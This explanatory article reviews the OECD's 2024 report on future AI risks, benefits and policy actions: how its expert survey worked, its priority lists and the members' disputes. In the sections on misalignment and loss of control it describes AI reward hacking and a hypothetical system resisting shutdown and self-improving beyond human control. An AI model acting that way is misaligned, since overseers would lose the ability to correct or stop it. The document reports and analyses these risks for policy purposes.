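# The OECD expert group's 2024 report on future AI risks, benefits and policy priorities

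## What is the report, and how were its priorities chosen?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an international organisation of 38 member countries that works on economic and social policy. On 14 November 2024 it published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, a 71-page paper on the possible futures of artificial intelligence (AI) and what governments could do now to influence them. The paper centres on lists of ten priority benefits of AI, ten priority risks and ten priority policy actions. These thirty priorities come from a pool of 125 candidates that an advisory panel, the Expert Group on AI Futures, helped collect and rated in a survey. The paper also includes a gap analysis, which compares each recommended action with what governments were already doing.

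The paper does not bind member countries. The OECD labels it a policy paper and published it as number 27 in the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers, a series that also includes working papers. Formal decisions belong to the OECD Council, which oversees committees of national delegates. Even the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019, are a recommendation and not a treaty. An expert group has even less formal authority. The OECD's concept note for the group says that its network of AI experts, formed in 2020, advises the Working Party on AI Governance (the national delegates who deal with AI policy) "in an informal capacity".

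The experts supplied ideas, ratings and comments, while the OECD's permanent staff, the secretariat, ran the survey and handled the draft. In June 2024, the plan was for the working party to review the draft before publication. The OECD says the group's insights "informed" the report, which does not mean that every member endorsed its lists.

Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi and Michael Schönstein chaired the group. Russell is a computer scientist who directs the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Rossi leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Schönstein is a German official who headed strategic foresight at the federal labour ministry when the group began and soon afterwards moved to digital policy at the Federal Chancellery. The group started with 54 experts from at least 21 countries, about a third of them women, and had more than 65 members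 by June 2024.

### From a workshop on extreme risks to a standing group

The expert group grew out of concern about catastrophic risks. On 20 October 2022, the OECD's AI Unit and its Strategic Foresight Unit held a closed workshop under an initiative called Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks. (Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to improve present decisions, rather than to predict one outcome.) Eleven outside experts attended, some from Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind and others from institutes concerned with catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to the OECD's summary, they agreed that future AI could produce critical and potentially existential risks and that governments should attend to them. Several of the dangers they named, including AI in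 critical infrastructure and the concentration of power in a few companies, are also among the 2024 report's ten priority risks.

The OECD described the workshop as a first scoping discussion among people focused on long-term risks and said it would seek broader input, which it did. When the co-chairs announced the new group in July 2023, the day before its first meeting, they wrote on the OECD's AI site that they had sought variety in gender, geography, subject and "positions on current debates in the AI community". Members came from the AI Now Institute and the digital-rights organisation Access Now as well as from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Still, seven of the eleven outside experts from October 2022 were among the 54 people listed as participants in the first meeting. The survey that followed therefore shows the views of a broad but hand-picked group, not a random sample of the field.

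At that first meeting, on 13 July 2023, the members disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks. The OECD's concept note had described a "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for the possibility of AGI. But according to the OECD's summary of the meeting, members differed over whether AGI could come about, what its effects might be and how much attention it deserved compared with the harms of narrower systems. They agreed that the group should respect diverging views and not force a consensus. A survey suits such a group better than a negotiated text because it can include every member's answers, even when they differ widely.

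The secretariat also laid out a plan of work. The group would take stock of possible risks, benefits and policies, decide which to concentrate on, develop scenarios around them, look for gaps in existing governance and finally make recommendations. The questionnaire was part of the second step. It was originally meant to help decide what the group should work on over the coming year and to inform the OECD's own research, but by the time it was sent out, its question was about what governments should focus on.

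### What members had to judge

The secretariat drafted a list of candidate priorities from its own research and from earlier events and roundtables, and group members commented on the draft and added to it between meetings. According to the OECD's summary of the group's second meeting, held in two sessions in September 2023, the list had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions", the OECD's word at the time for policy options. The survey, which opened in August 2023, required two ratings from 0 to 10 for each item, one for importance and one for actionability, or 262 ratings in total.

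Members rated importance by how much governments should focus on an item, considering both the size of its possible effects and their probability. The secretariat defined the even numbers on the scale. A 0 meant the item was of no importance to governments, a 2 that it was marginal, a 4 that it was somewhat important, and a 6 that it was "an important issue, but not among the most important". An 8 put the item among the most important issues for governments and the international community, and a 10 made it the most important of all. Taken literally, these definitions allowed each member only one 10 in the whole survey and compared each item with everything governments deal with, not just with other AI items, though members may not have taken them literally.

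The rating combines size and probability into one number, so readers cannot tell why a score is low. Members might give a 3 to either a very unlikely catastrophe or a nearly certain but minor harm.

Actionability measured how much difference a group of like-minded countries could make over the next 10 to 20 years, assuming they had the political will. Members were asked to consider feasibility, complexity, technical ability and money. A 0 meant that governments had no meaningful way to affect the item, even together. A 5 meant that they would have some influence, but that success might be partial or uncertain, or might take unusually large resources or a high level of global collaboration. A 10 meant near certainty that the like-minded governments could do almost the whole job by themselves. Because the scores assume political will, a high score does not mean that governments are likely to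 act.

The secretariat also calculated the variance of each item's ratings, a measure of how far they spread around their average, and used it as a sign of disagreement. The standard method is to square each rating's distance from the average, then average the squares. Suppose four members rate one risk 7, 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 10, 4 and 4. Both risks average 7. The first has a variance of 0 because every rating equals the average, while the second has a variance of 9 because every rating is 3 points away and 3 squared is 9. A list sorted only by average would rank the two risks equally and hide the members' disagreement about the second.

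*The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of the OECD's *Digital Economy Outlook*, reports that respondents to the 2023 survey rated loss of control as both one of the most important and one of the least important risks. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. Respondents also ranked a closely related worry, the lack of robust methods for aligning AI with human values, among the most important risks. Ranking items by average score can hide a split like the one over loss of control. If half the members give an item 10 and half give it 0, its average is 5, and a list of the highest averages will leave it out even though half the group thinks nothing matters more.

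Each item had two scores, so the secretariat could plot them all on a chart with four quadrants. It later renamed three of the quadrants.

| Importance | Actionability | First name | Later name |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low-hanging fruit | Policy opportunities |
| High | Low | Dedicated attention needed | Heightened attention needed |
| Low | High | Nice to haves | Nice to haves |
| Low | Low | Not worth it | Not high priority |

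In another invented case, a risk averages 8.5 for importance and 3 for actionability. The members think it matters a great deal but doubt that governments could do much about it, so it belongs under "heightened attention needed". The new labels are milder than the old ones, and in the bottom row this changes the meaning. Low scores on both scales mean that other things should come first, which is a much weaker claim than saying an item is not worth any effort.

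### From 131 items to ten of each

The secretariat first used the scores to build scenarios. At the September meeting, Hamish Hobbs of the Strategic Foresight Unit said his team had taken the top 20 per cent of items by importance (about 26 of the 131) and kept those that were also in the upper half of the actionability scale. From these the team drew six features of a desirable future and six of an undesirable one. Many of these features are opposites. For example, the desirable future includes controlled training and deployment of high-risk models and widely distributed benefits, while the undesirable one includes a lack of governance over such models and benefits that go to a select few.

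That double filter makes sense for an exercise about what policy can change. However, it excludes anything that members thought was grave but largely beyond governments' reach, which the "heightened attention needed" quadrant was meant to capture.

The expert group's third meeting, on 9 November 2023, was an exercise on the scenarios, and the recording is on the OECD's *AI Futures* page. Members explored possible benefits and risks and how policymakers could begin to address them now. The secretariat said the aim was to find out which policies would push the world towards the good futures and away from the bad ones. Schönstein told the expert group in November 2024 that the scenarios had been a key input to a meeting of the OECD's Global Strategy Group on the governance of AI, according to the OECD's (2025) summary of the expert group's sixth meeting.

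By June 2024 the pool had shrunk from 131 items to 125, with five fewer risks and one fewer policy option. It now held 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The OECD gives no reason for the change in its summary of that month's meeting. The secretariat may have merged overlapping items, but that is a guess.

In the same summary, Rossi described a draft report that would prioritise the "top 10 most important items" among the benefits, the risks and the policy options. This is the closest thing to a selection rule. If "important" means what it did in the survey, actionability played no part in the final selection, and a risk could reach the top ten even if members thought governments could do little about it. The scenario work had followed a different rule, with two filters.

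Choosing ten items for each list made some lists more selective than others. The ten priority benefits were nearly half of the 21 candidates, while the ten risks were about a quarter of 38 and the ten policy actions roughly 15 per cent of 66. In the early results, members also rated risks as somewhat more important than benefits, so a single list of the thirty highest scores might well have included fewer than ten benefits.

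It is hard to judge how firm the rankings are, because the OECD does not give the number of members who answered or the score of any item in its summary of the September 2023 meeting, Rossi's June 2024 recap or its article about the report. In September 2023 it withheld the results because answers were still arriving and the figures had changed since the meeting. It promised final results in two reports, one on milestones and benefits and another on solutions and governance. By the following June, it planned a single report.

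It is safest to treat each list of ten as unranked, since the order may not reflect the scores. The OECD's article *AI's potential futures* numbers the items from 1 to 10 but does not state that the numbers are ranks. The other evidence is thin and mixed. The *Outlook* chapter lists five solutions that surveyed members agreed were the most important. Liability rules come first in that list and also among the article's ten policy actions, but another of the five, controlled training and deployment of high-risk models, has no entry of its own in the ten. The report's abstract mentions investment in AI safety before risk management, while the article has them in the opposite order.

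### What the members themselves objected to

Having seen the early results, members generally liked the survey's design and range of options, but they also had complaints. The simplest, from some members, was that the questionnaire would need to be shortened before the OECD could use it with a wider audience. This is understandable, since it asked for 262 ratings. The summary includes no reply to the complaint.

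A more consequential worry was that readers might take a low score on the second scale, actionability, to mean low priority, when it means only that members expected action to be difficult. The secretariat accepted this and promised to make the meaning clear when it published the results. The article on the report leaves out actionability. This avoids the misreading, but governments cannot tell from the article which of the ten risks the experts thought they could do most to address.

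Some members suspected that the ratings favoured familiar topics. They argued that people give more weight to what they already know, and that AI safety is something people can grasp, which might explain some of the high scores in that area. They thought the same bias might explain why risks scored higher than benefits. This is a serious objection to any survey about the future, because a development that nobody has imagined yet will score badly or never reach the list. It is also difficult to test, because safety would also score highly if it really were the most pressing matter. The members suggested that the OECD write a few visions of the future to help ground people's thinking, and the secretariat replied that later work would have a narrower scope and rely more on hypothetical scenarios. The November exercise partly did this, but it started from the survey's top-rated items, so any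 bias in the ratings would have carried over into the scenarios.

Another comment was that the survey focused on the size of effects and barely covered how fast they might arrive, though a society can adapt to a gradual change that would overwhelm it if it came in two years. The secretariat replied that it would address time horizons in a separate forecasting effort, which it later set up with the forecasting company Hypermind. There is no recorded reply to a related comment that the harm also depends on how well people and institutions learn and adjust, or to the suggestion that funding and adoption should have had separate ratings instead of being included in, or left out of, a general score for actionability.

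The members returned most often to their own disagreements. They proposed repeating the survey later to see whether opinions had changed, and discussing the items on which answers varied widely to find out why. They also pointed to the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a controversy until they can agree on a fair description of it, even if they still disagree about the substance. The secretariat said it would consider a second survey and look into the disputed items at future meetings. It also promised to let members review drafts so that everyone could accept the account of each debate as fair.

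The group had still not settled how to handle internal disagreement when it met on 14 November 2024, the day the report was published. Participants asked for a clear process for doing so, and for publications that could reflect the disagreement. One expert suggested collecting opinions and publishing the full distribution of responses instead of relying on consensus. The secretariat had been calculating a measure of the spread of responses for each item since the first results came in.

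## Which risks and benefits did the report put first?

The ten priority risks range from deliberate misuse of AI to slow shifts in wealth and power. In its article on the report, the OECD describes all ten as already present and in need of "immediate and sustained attention", but some of its examples, such as AI that fabricates entire histories, go well beyond the present. Most entries combine an already observable harm with a forecast that it will grow, and the evidence is usually better for the harm than for the forecast.

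### The ten risks

Sophisticated cyber threats come first in the article's order, which may not be a ranking. AI can automate parts of an attack and reduce the expertise an attacker needs, so more people can attempt one. The OECD's examples are convincing phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money, and searches for weak points in energy grids. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, the report found that generative AI contributed to an 8 per cent rise in cyberattacks in 2023. That is weak evidence, because many other things could have contributed to the rise. There are more recent signs that the capability is real. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Outpace Traditional Defenses, Escalating Global Security Risks* (2025), covers warnings from Stanford research and security experts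 that AI hacking tools now surpass some human hackers. The entry concerns harm that such tools could plausibly cause, so it doesn't show how much damage attackers have done with them.

The report next lists manipulation and disinformation, and its abstract adds fraud. Synthetic text and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) are becoming hard to tell from the real thing, and political campaigns can produce them quickly and in bulk. In its *Outlook* chapter, the OECD cites research that found no reliable way to identify AI-generated content, even with watermarks. PPC Land reports that the paper also covers "compositional deepfakes", which present a credible but wholly invented narrative, and that it acknowledges experts who think the fears about disinformation are overblown. Later evidence is clearer for fraud. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says in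 its coverage of the International AI Safety Report 2026 that scammers increasingly use deepfakes to imitate executives or family members and get victims to transfer money. Because these scams deceive individuals, they do not settle whether deepfakes can persuade enough people to change elections.

The third entry is race dynamics, meaning competition that rewards speed in AI development over safety. Suppose two companies each need six more months to test a new system. If both wait, neither loses ground. But either could win customers by releasing early, and each knows the other could too, so both may cut their testing short even though both would have preferred to wait. The Harris School of Public Policy at the University of Chicago describes a model of AI development in which firms sometimes support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with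 rivals. Countries can face the same problem. One of the undesirable futures the OECD presented to the group in September 2023 was a race to the bottom on safety and ethics, in which international competition also prevents countries from agreeing on shared rules.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues objectives that differ from what the people affected by it intend or value. The OECD uses the example of software that screens job applications. An employer wants the best candidates, but the software learns from past hiring decisions and may repeat any discrimination in them, even though nobody asked it to. A related problem is reward hacking, in which a system finds an unforeseen way to score well on the measure its designers chose. The OECD's *Outlook* chapter uses social media to illustrate the general problem. A system built to increase engagement might promote extreme views because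 they keep people on the site. The article on the report also mentions "possible catastrophic consequences" as AI becomes more autonomous, but it does not explain how a problem like biased hiring could become a catastrophe.

Excessive concentration of power is the fifth risk. A few companies in a few countries dominate AI research and the computing infrastructure needed to train advanced models, and this concentration is well documented. Smaller firms that build on those models come to depend on the companies that own them. Investment is concentrated too. According to the OECD, venture capital investment in generative AI start-ups rose from $1.3 billion in 2022 to $17.8 billion in 2023, largely because Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. At the June 2024 meeting, one member of the expert group worried that commercial research was becoming less creative and more focused on products,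 according to the OECD's summary. The article also reports that some experts think companies could turn control of the market into political power, and even into mass surveillance or authoritarian rule, though the step to authoritarian rule is conjecture.

The sixth risk is incidents and disasters in critical systems. Operators add AI to hospitals, transport, finance and energy because it can make them faster, cheaper or more reliable, but a failure can affect everyone who depends on the service. The OECD's examples include incorrect diagnoses, traffic accidents, financial market collapses and failures of the water or electricity supply. People tend to trust a machine's output because it appears rational and neutral (automation bias), so human supervisors may not catch the error.

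Invasive surveillance comes seventh. AI makes it practical to search huge amounts of data, so authorities can track individuals by their faces or censor online conversations as they happen. Greater accuracy makes this tracking a bigger threat to people's freedom, but inaccurate systems lead to mistakes. The OECD notes that facial recognition has contributed to wrongful arrests, mostly in communities of colour, and that a Chinese system once mistook a face on a bus for a jaywalker.

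The eighth risk is that governments cannot keep up with the technology. When rules are out of date, businesses and the public may not know who is responsible for what. The OECD says members of the expert group gave privacy law as an example in June 2024. Many privacy rules date from a time when technology was simpler, and they protect data about individuals. AI developers use aggregated data, which can still be used to identify and profile particular people or groups, so existing laws may not cover the practice that causes the harm.

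The ninth risk is opacity. Large models contain billions of parameters, the numerical values a model acquires in training, and even their developers often cannot explain how a model arrived at an answer. Developers may also keep information about their models secret for business reasons. Both problems make it difficult to find and correct harmful behaviour or to hold anyone accountable for it. The OECD also sees a legal difficulty, because European Union data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

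The last of the ten risks is greater inequality. Wealthier people and countries can obtain and use AI more easily, so they may benefit first and most. In June 2024 a member of the group observed that some regions had tremendous computing resources and others practically none. The OECD also found that English accounts for more than half of the open-source training datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. It warned that a shortage of digital text in other languages could limit what their speakers gain from AI.

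### The ten benefits

In the OECD's article, the list of benefits begins with faster scientific discovery. The example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. The other nine are:

- economic growth and productivity
- less poverty and inequality
- progress on global challenges such as climate change
- better decisions and forecasts
- better production and distribution of information
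- improved healthcare and education
- better jobs
- stronger citizens and civil society
- more transparent and accountable institutions

Most of these are conditional. For instance, jobs improve if AI takes over dull or dangerous tasks, but not if employers mainly use it to monitor their staff.

Of the benefits, the report quantifies only the economic one. Some estimates put the gain at 1 to 7 per cent of global GDP by 2033. The top figure matches Goldman Sachs's estimate that generative AI alone could raise global GDP by 7 per cent over ten years. Spread evenly over a decade, a gain of 1 to 7 per cent would add about 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

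The article also mentions a speculative tenfold increase over several decades if developers create some form of AGI. How remarkable that would be depends on the number of decades. Tenfold growth in 30 years would require about 8 per cent a year, far above any rate the world economy has sustained. Over 50 years, it would require 4.7 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, which is not unusual, the economy would grow tenfold in 78 years even without AGI.

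Evidence from individual firms does not narrow the range much. PPC Land reports that, according to the paper, firms that use AI tend to be more productive, but that it is hard to show that AI is the cause. Productive firms may be quicker to adopt it.

### Where a benefit and a risk are two sides of one thing

Inequality is on both the list of benefits and the list of risks. The OECD says AI could reduce it if the economic gains are widely shared, and increase it if the rich get most of them. Several other benefits correspond more loosely to risks.

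| What AI affects | Priority benefit | Priority risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between rich and poor | Widely shared gains narrow it | Unequal access widens it |
| Information | More people get reliable data | Fakes spread and trust falls |
| Public decisions | Analysis of government data exposes waste | Nobody can explain a system's output |
| Citizens and the state | Citizens monitor their governments | Governments monitor their citizens |

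In every row but one, the benefit and the risk can arrive together. For example, a country could have both better public data and more deepfakes. The exception is the gap between rich and poor, which is a single quantity and cannot rise and fall at the same time.

Even the first row is complicated, because the benefit covers both poverty and inequality, which can move in opposite directions. Suppose average income is $50,000 in one country and $2,000 in another. If AI raises the first by 10 per cent and the second by 5 per cent, the averages become $55,000 and $2,100. AI could then have reduced poverty in the poorer country while increasing inequality between the two, since the richer country's average income would be about 26 times the poorer country's, up from 25.

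### How the risks make one another worse

Race dynamics probably affect more of the other risks than any other entry. A company in a hurry does less testing, so it is less likely to notice that a system is misaligned. If a hospital or power company then installs the system, an incident there becomes more likely. Faster releases also leave regulators further behind and unable to insist on more testing.

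Opacity is the only risk that the OECD explicitly calls cross-cutting. It makes misalignment harder to detect. An employer that sees only a score for each candidate, not the reasons behind it, may not discover that its software rejects people because of where they live until it has rejected hundreds of them, if it ever does. Opacity makes accidents harder to investigate for the same reason, and it leaves regulators dependent on what developers choose to tell them.

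Disinformation can also make AI systems less reliable, including those that have nothing to do with politics. In its *Outlook* chapter, the OECD describes a vicious cycle in which AI fills the internet with inaccurate material that developers then use to train new models. It cites research that found training on AI-generated content can cause lasting defects in a model.

Reducing some of the risks can increase others. When companies release models openly, for example, smaller firms become less dependent on a few suppliers, but people with bad intentions also get models with weak safeguards or none. Similarly, more competition would make power less concentrated but could also intensify the race between companies.

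These links are plausible, but they rest mostly on reasoning rather than measurement. They also make the survey harder to interpret, because members rated each item separately. A member who thought opacity mattered mainly because it led to accidents could have counted the harm under opacity, accidents, or both.

### Where loss of control and AGI fit in

The ten risks in the OECD's article do not include a separate entry for loss of control. The closest is misalignment, which DataGuidance's *International*, a legal-news notice about the report, describes as "unexpected harms from misalignment of AI with human stakeholders' preferences". A misaligned system pursues something people do not want, but they lose control only if they can no longer stop it. For example, biased hiring software is misaligned, but an employer can still switch it off.

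The OECD's *Outlook* chapter explains that a capable system with an ordinary goal may develop subgoals, which are steps towards that goal that its designers did not anticipate. It might resist being switched off, because that would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. If it could also improve itself, its abilities might grow too quickly for people to keep control. All of this could happen without the system being hostile to anyone. Critics reply that such scenarios depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is hypothetical and may be extremely hard to build, and that worrying about misalignment in such a system is premature. Others object that many serious risks do not require AGI, so concentrating on it distracts from them.

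The expert group had much the same argument at its meeting on 25 June 2024. According to the OECD's summary, several members wanted to study how governments could prepare if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, as some experts and company leaders had predicted. They proposed separate work on AGI scenarios, including how to align such systems with human preferences and how people might struggle to control them. Other participants thought AGI already received too much attention. One argued that people had probably overestimated generative AI at first, that narrower systems could still pose tremendous challenges, and that large technology companies often promoted talk of AGI to attract funding. Another wanted the group to begin with the risks that had the most evidence.

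That last proposal favours dangers that already occur every day, because one that has never occurred will always have less evidence behind it, however serious it might be. But if evidence did not matter, people could argue for putting almost any imagined catastrophe first. Another option, which Rossi presented at the same meeting, was to set out the different sides of the debate over loss of control so that policymakers could understand them.

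The OECD's summary of the group's November 2024 meeting mentions neither AGI nor loss of control, but *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024), published by the research firm Emerj, describes "a notable divide" over AGI. Daniel Faggella, who runs Emerj and had been part of the OECD's expert network since 2018, attended the meeting. According to Emerj, some participants were concerned about losing control of advanced AI, but the majority hesitated to make this a near-term focus. This is one firm's impression and includes no count of opinions. Those who hesitated may also still have thought that loss of control could happen eventually.

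The two accounts are compatible. Both record support for scenario planning, and the official summary includes a plan to define possible future AI capabilities and study "if, when, and how" they might emerge. Such scenarios could address many of the same questions without requiring members to agree on what AGI means.

At the same meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a colleague presented a draft of an international scientific report on AI safety. According to the OECD, one of the draft's findings was that experts disagree about some risks mainly because they disagree about how fast AI capabilities will advance. If that also explains the split over loss of control, some of the disagreement should shrink as people see how fast AI improves, but the disagreement over how much evidence a government needs before it acts would remain.

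A person can also doubt that AGI is near and still expect catastrophes. In *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, and loss of control could hardly account for all 18.

Lawmakers have begun to name loss of control. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by November 2025 loss of control appeared in California's Senate Bill 53, a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some leading AI companies had also included it in their safety policies.

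## What did the report tell governments to do?

Most of the ten policy actions deal with risks, and only the last aims mainly at securing particular benefits. The OECD's article explains the purpose of each action but does not match it to entries on the other two lists, so the right-hand column here is an inference from those explanations.

| Action | What governments would do | Main risk or benefit concerned |
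|---|---|---|
| Clear rules, especially on liability | Settle who is responsible when AI causes harm | Opacity, accidents, outdated rules |
| Red lines | Restrict or prohibit the most harmful uses | Surveillance, manipulation |
| Disclosure | Have developers reveal how they built and tested certain systems | Opacity |
| Risk management | Have organisations assess and monitor systems throughout their life cycle | Accidents, misalignment |
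| Action against racing | Agree on global safety standards | Race dynamics |
| Safety research | Fund work on alignment, interpretability and testing | Misalignment, opacity |
| Help for workers | Support retraining and lifelong learning | Job quality, inequality |
| Stronger civil society | Involve outside groups in policy and help them use AI | Empowered citizens |
| Limits on concentration | Protect competition and support technology that everyone can use | Concentration of power |
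| Targeted measures | Offer incentives for AI in fields such as healthcare | Healthcare, climate and other specific benefits |

The report's policy actions do not correspond exactly to its ten priority risks. Job losses are the reason for the action on workers but are not among the ten risks. Cyberattacks and disinformation are on the risk list, but neither has its own action. Such mismatches are to be expected from a survey in which members rated each policy option separately from the problem it might solve.

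The action on workers is also limited, because retraining helps only if there are other jobs to train for. The OECD partly concedes this by saying that policymakers should think more about long-term scenarios in which very advanced AI displaces labour and fundamentally changes wages and employment.

The OECD documents differ in how firm the advice is. The article tells governments to ban red-line uses outright and to make developers disclose critical information. *Steering AI's Future*, a later OECD paper (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), gives a more cautious list, which it attributes to the report. It says governments should "consider approaches to restrict or prevent" certain red-line uses and "require or promote" disclosure about some types of system. A government could satisfy that wording with a consultation on bans and a voluntary disclosure scheme. The cautious version is the better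 guide to what member countries would accept, because their delegates approved the later paper, while the article carries a disclaimer that the opinions are its authors' own.

### How four of the actions would change behaviour

Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. If a hospital's diagnostic system misses a tumour, the patient could blame the developer, the hospital or the doctor who accepted the result, and each could blame the others. The patient may also have to prove what went wrong inside a system that even its developer cannot fully explain. Clear rules would settle responsibility in advance, which the OECD expects to reduce uncertainty for businesses and consumers.

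The larger effect of liability rules should come before any accident, when a developer decides how much testing to do. Suppose an extra round of testing costs €1 million and cuts the chance of a €50 million accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The testing prevents €2 million of harm on average, so a developer that expects to pay for its accidents will do it. But if victims manage to prove their case only a quarter of the time, the testing saves the developer just €500,000 on average, which is less than it costs. Rules about evidence can therefore matter as much as rules about who is responsible.

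Liability is less effective when many parties contribute to a harm or when the harm spreads thinly over many people. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the opaque, diffuse and distributed nature of AI as a fundamental challenge for legal systems that have to allocate liability. The threat of liability also has a limited effect on a company when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, because it could not pay for all the damage.

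The OECD proposes red lines, or outright bans, for AI uses that can severely infringe human rights or are prone to misuse. Under risk management, a company may sell a dangerous system once it has reduced the danger enough, but no precaution makes a prohibited use legal. Developers and investors know this in advance, so they have little reason to spend money on a product that nobody may use. Taken literally, "prone to misuse" covers almost any general-purpose chatbot, so a workable ban has to name specific practices. According to PPC Land, the report also calls for international coordination to stop companies from moving a prohibited activity to a country that allows it.

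Records of past incidents could help governments decide where to draw the lines. According to The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report*, participants in a policy meeting led by the non-profit thought incidents could show when AI is approaching or crossing an existing line, and could also provide evidence for drawing new ones. This is sensible for harms that start small, but helps little with a catastrophe that gives no warning, because the evidence would come too late.

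Disclosure and risk management work best together. Risk management, as the OECD describes it, means assessing possible harms before deployment and measuring performance afterwards. A diagnostic tool might pass its initial tests and then become less accurate when the hospital replaces its scanners. Without continued monitoring, the doctors might not notice for months. But if a company does all of this in private, everyone else has to trust that it was done. If the company has to disclose how it built and tested the system, it can't hide a skipped test without lying, and regulators can check its work.

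None of this requires explaining a model's inner workings. A developer can state which groups of patients it tested a tool on even if it cannot say why the tool flagged a particular scan. So governments can demand disclosure now, while models are still opaque, though patients will still not be able to learn the reason for a diagnosis.

The OECD wants governments to set global standards that require every company to finish testing its products, so that competition doesn't push companies to cut testing short. Companies could try to agree to this themselves, but an agreement to delay their products might break competition law, and each would have a reason to cheat.

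A standard of this kind has to cover every serious competitor, and somebody has to be able to check compliance. If one country stays out, its companies can release early while the others wait, and the pressure to race returns. That makes cooperation the most fragile of the four. A country can pass liability rules, bans or disclosure duties by itself and still get some benefit from them. The survey's actionability rating may have obscured this difference, since it was based on what a group of like-minded countries could achieve, and the countries hardest to bring into a safety agreement are likely to be outside that group.

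### What was already under way in 2024

According to PPC Land, the report's gap analysis treated the EU's AI Act, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and national AI strategies as signs of momentum, but concluded that current efforts were insufficient for the scale of the challenge. It said that regulators needed more resources, governments needed more technical expertise of their own, and there were too few ways to monitor AI and respond to problems. It expected developing countries to find this hardest and advised them to begin with basic rules and work towards fuller oversight. The OECD's article says foresight also needs more investment.

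The two best-known examples show how much had yet to be put into practice when the report came out in November 2024. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, had become law that August, but even its prohibitions would not apply until February 2025. The Hiroshima process had produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, but companies did not yet have a common format for reporting what they had done to follow it. A 2022 European proposal on liability had still not been agreed.

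In June 2024, some members of the expert group had pointed to another gap. They observed that regulations and voluntary commitments mostly concern the companies that develop AI and largely leave out those that supply the computing power. According to the OECD's summary, one member compared these suppliers to banks, which can suspend an account over a suspicious card payment until the matter is resolved. The member asked whether a computing provider could do the same if AI development raised red flags. The idea is attractive because there are far fewer large providers than users of AI. However, banks have spent decades learning to recognize fraud, and it is less clear how a company renting out chips would recognize a dangerous training run.

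### Where the members disagreed

Members of the expert group were arguing about regulation well before the report appeared. According to the OECD's summary of their September 2023 meeting, they seemed to agree that a full ban on advanced AI would be harmful and that more controlled releases might be beneficial. The summary also records several disputes, without naming the speakers.

One was over whether AI needs its own rules. An expert suggested that other kinds of law, data protection in particular, might be the most effective way to manage some of the harms, because strengthening individual rights protects people from more than AI. Another wanted to concentrate on governments' capacity to regulate AI specifically and listed what this would take:

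- technical capacity, larger budgets and authority
- the legal power to impose penalties
- enough international collaboration to prevent substitution effects, as when a company moves its work to a laxer country
- political support in communities around the world

Nearly everything on that list would be just as useful to a data protection authority, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. AI-specific rules have the stronger case where older law gives little guidance, for example on how a developer should test a powerful model before releasing it.

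Members also differed over whether to begin with governance or technical safety. One thought that debates about AI's broad effects on society should come before narrower ones about safety, because the broader debates let governments consider all their options and because countries in the Global South have very different needs. The reply was that governance was the final goal, but that encouraging safety work was a fundamental step towards it because it would increase governments' capacity to regulate. This is true for some rules, since a regulator cannot enforce a rule against deceptive systems, for example, without a reliable test for deception. But governments can decide other questions, such as whether police should use facial recognition at a demonstration, without waiting for safety research.

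The experts disagreed more sharply about comparing AI with nuclear technology, whose treaties are often held up as a model by people who want international rules for AI. One expert objected that the comparison fails very quickly, because AI becomes embedded in society and its harms aren't physical or visible like those of a nuclear weapon. Others answered that radiation is invisible too, and that the group should explain how the two technologies are alike and how they differ. They were right about radiation, but visibility is probably not what matters most for a treaty. Inspectors can measure enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hide, whereas anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them. By June 2024 the group was drafting a paper on this and other analogies, including biological weapons.

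At a meeting in November 2024, on the day the report came out, an expert welcomed a proposed project on red lines but warned that prohibitions could also restrict potentially useful applications, according to the OECD's summary. The expert suggested studying how to prohibit harmful practices effectively with as few unintended consequences as possible. Lawmakers might do this by including exceptions. The AI Act, for example, bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical and safety purposes. However, companies will argue about whether they qualify for such exceptions.

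In September 2023, an expert argued that democracies should deploy AI once it satisfies a majority and accommodate everyone else later, because seeking compromise between opposite extremes is slow and delays the benefits. The argument has no recorded reply. It is in tension with the report's action on civil society, which would bring more groups into policymaking. It also relies on people being able to undo the harm to a minority afterwards, which is doubtful for something like a wrongful arrest.

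### Where the four actions stand in late 2026

Governments have since acted in all four areas, but not necessarily because of the OECD's advice. The AI Act and the Hiroshima code both predate the report.

The EU has dropped the measure closest to the report's recommendation on liability. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, required courts to presume that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it withdrew it later that year.

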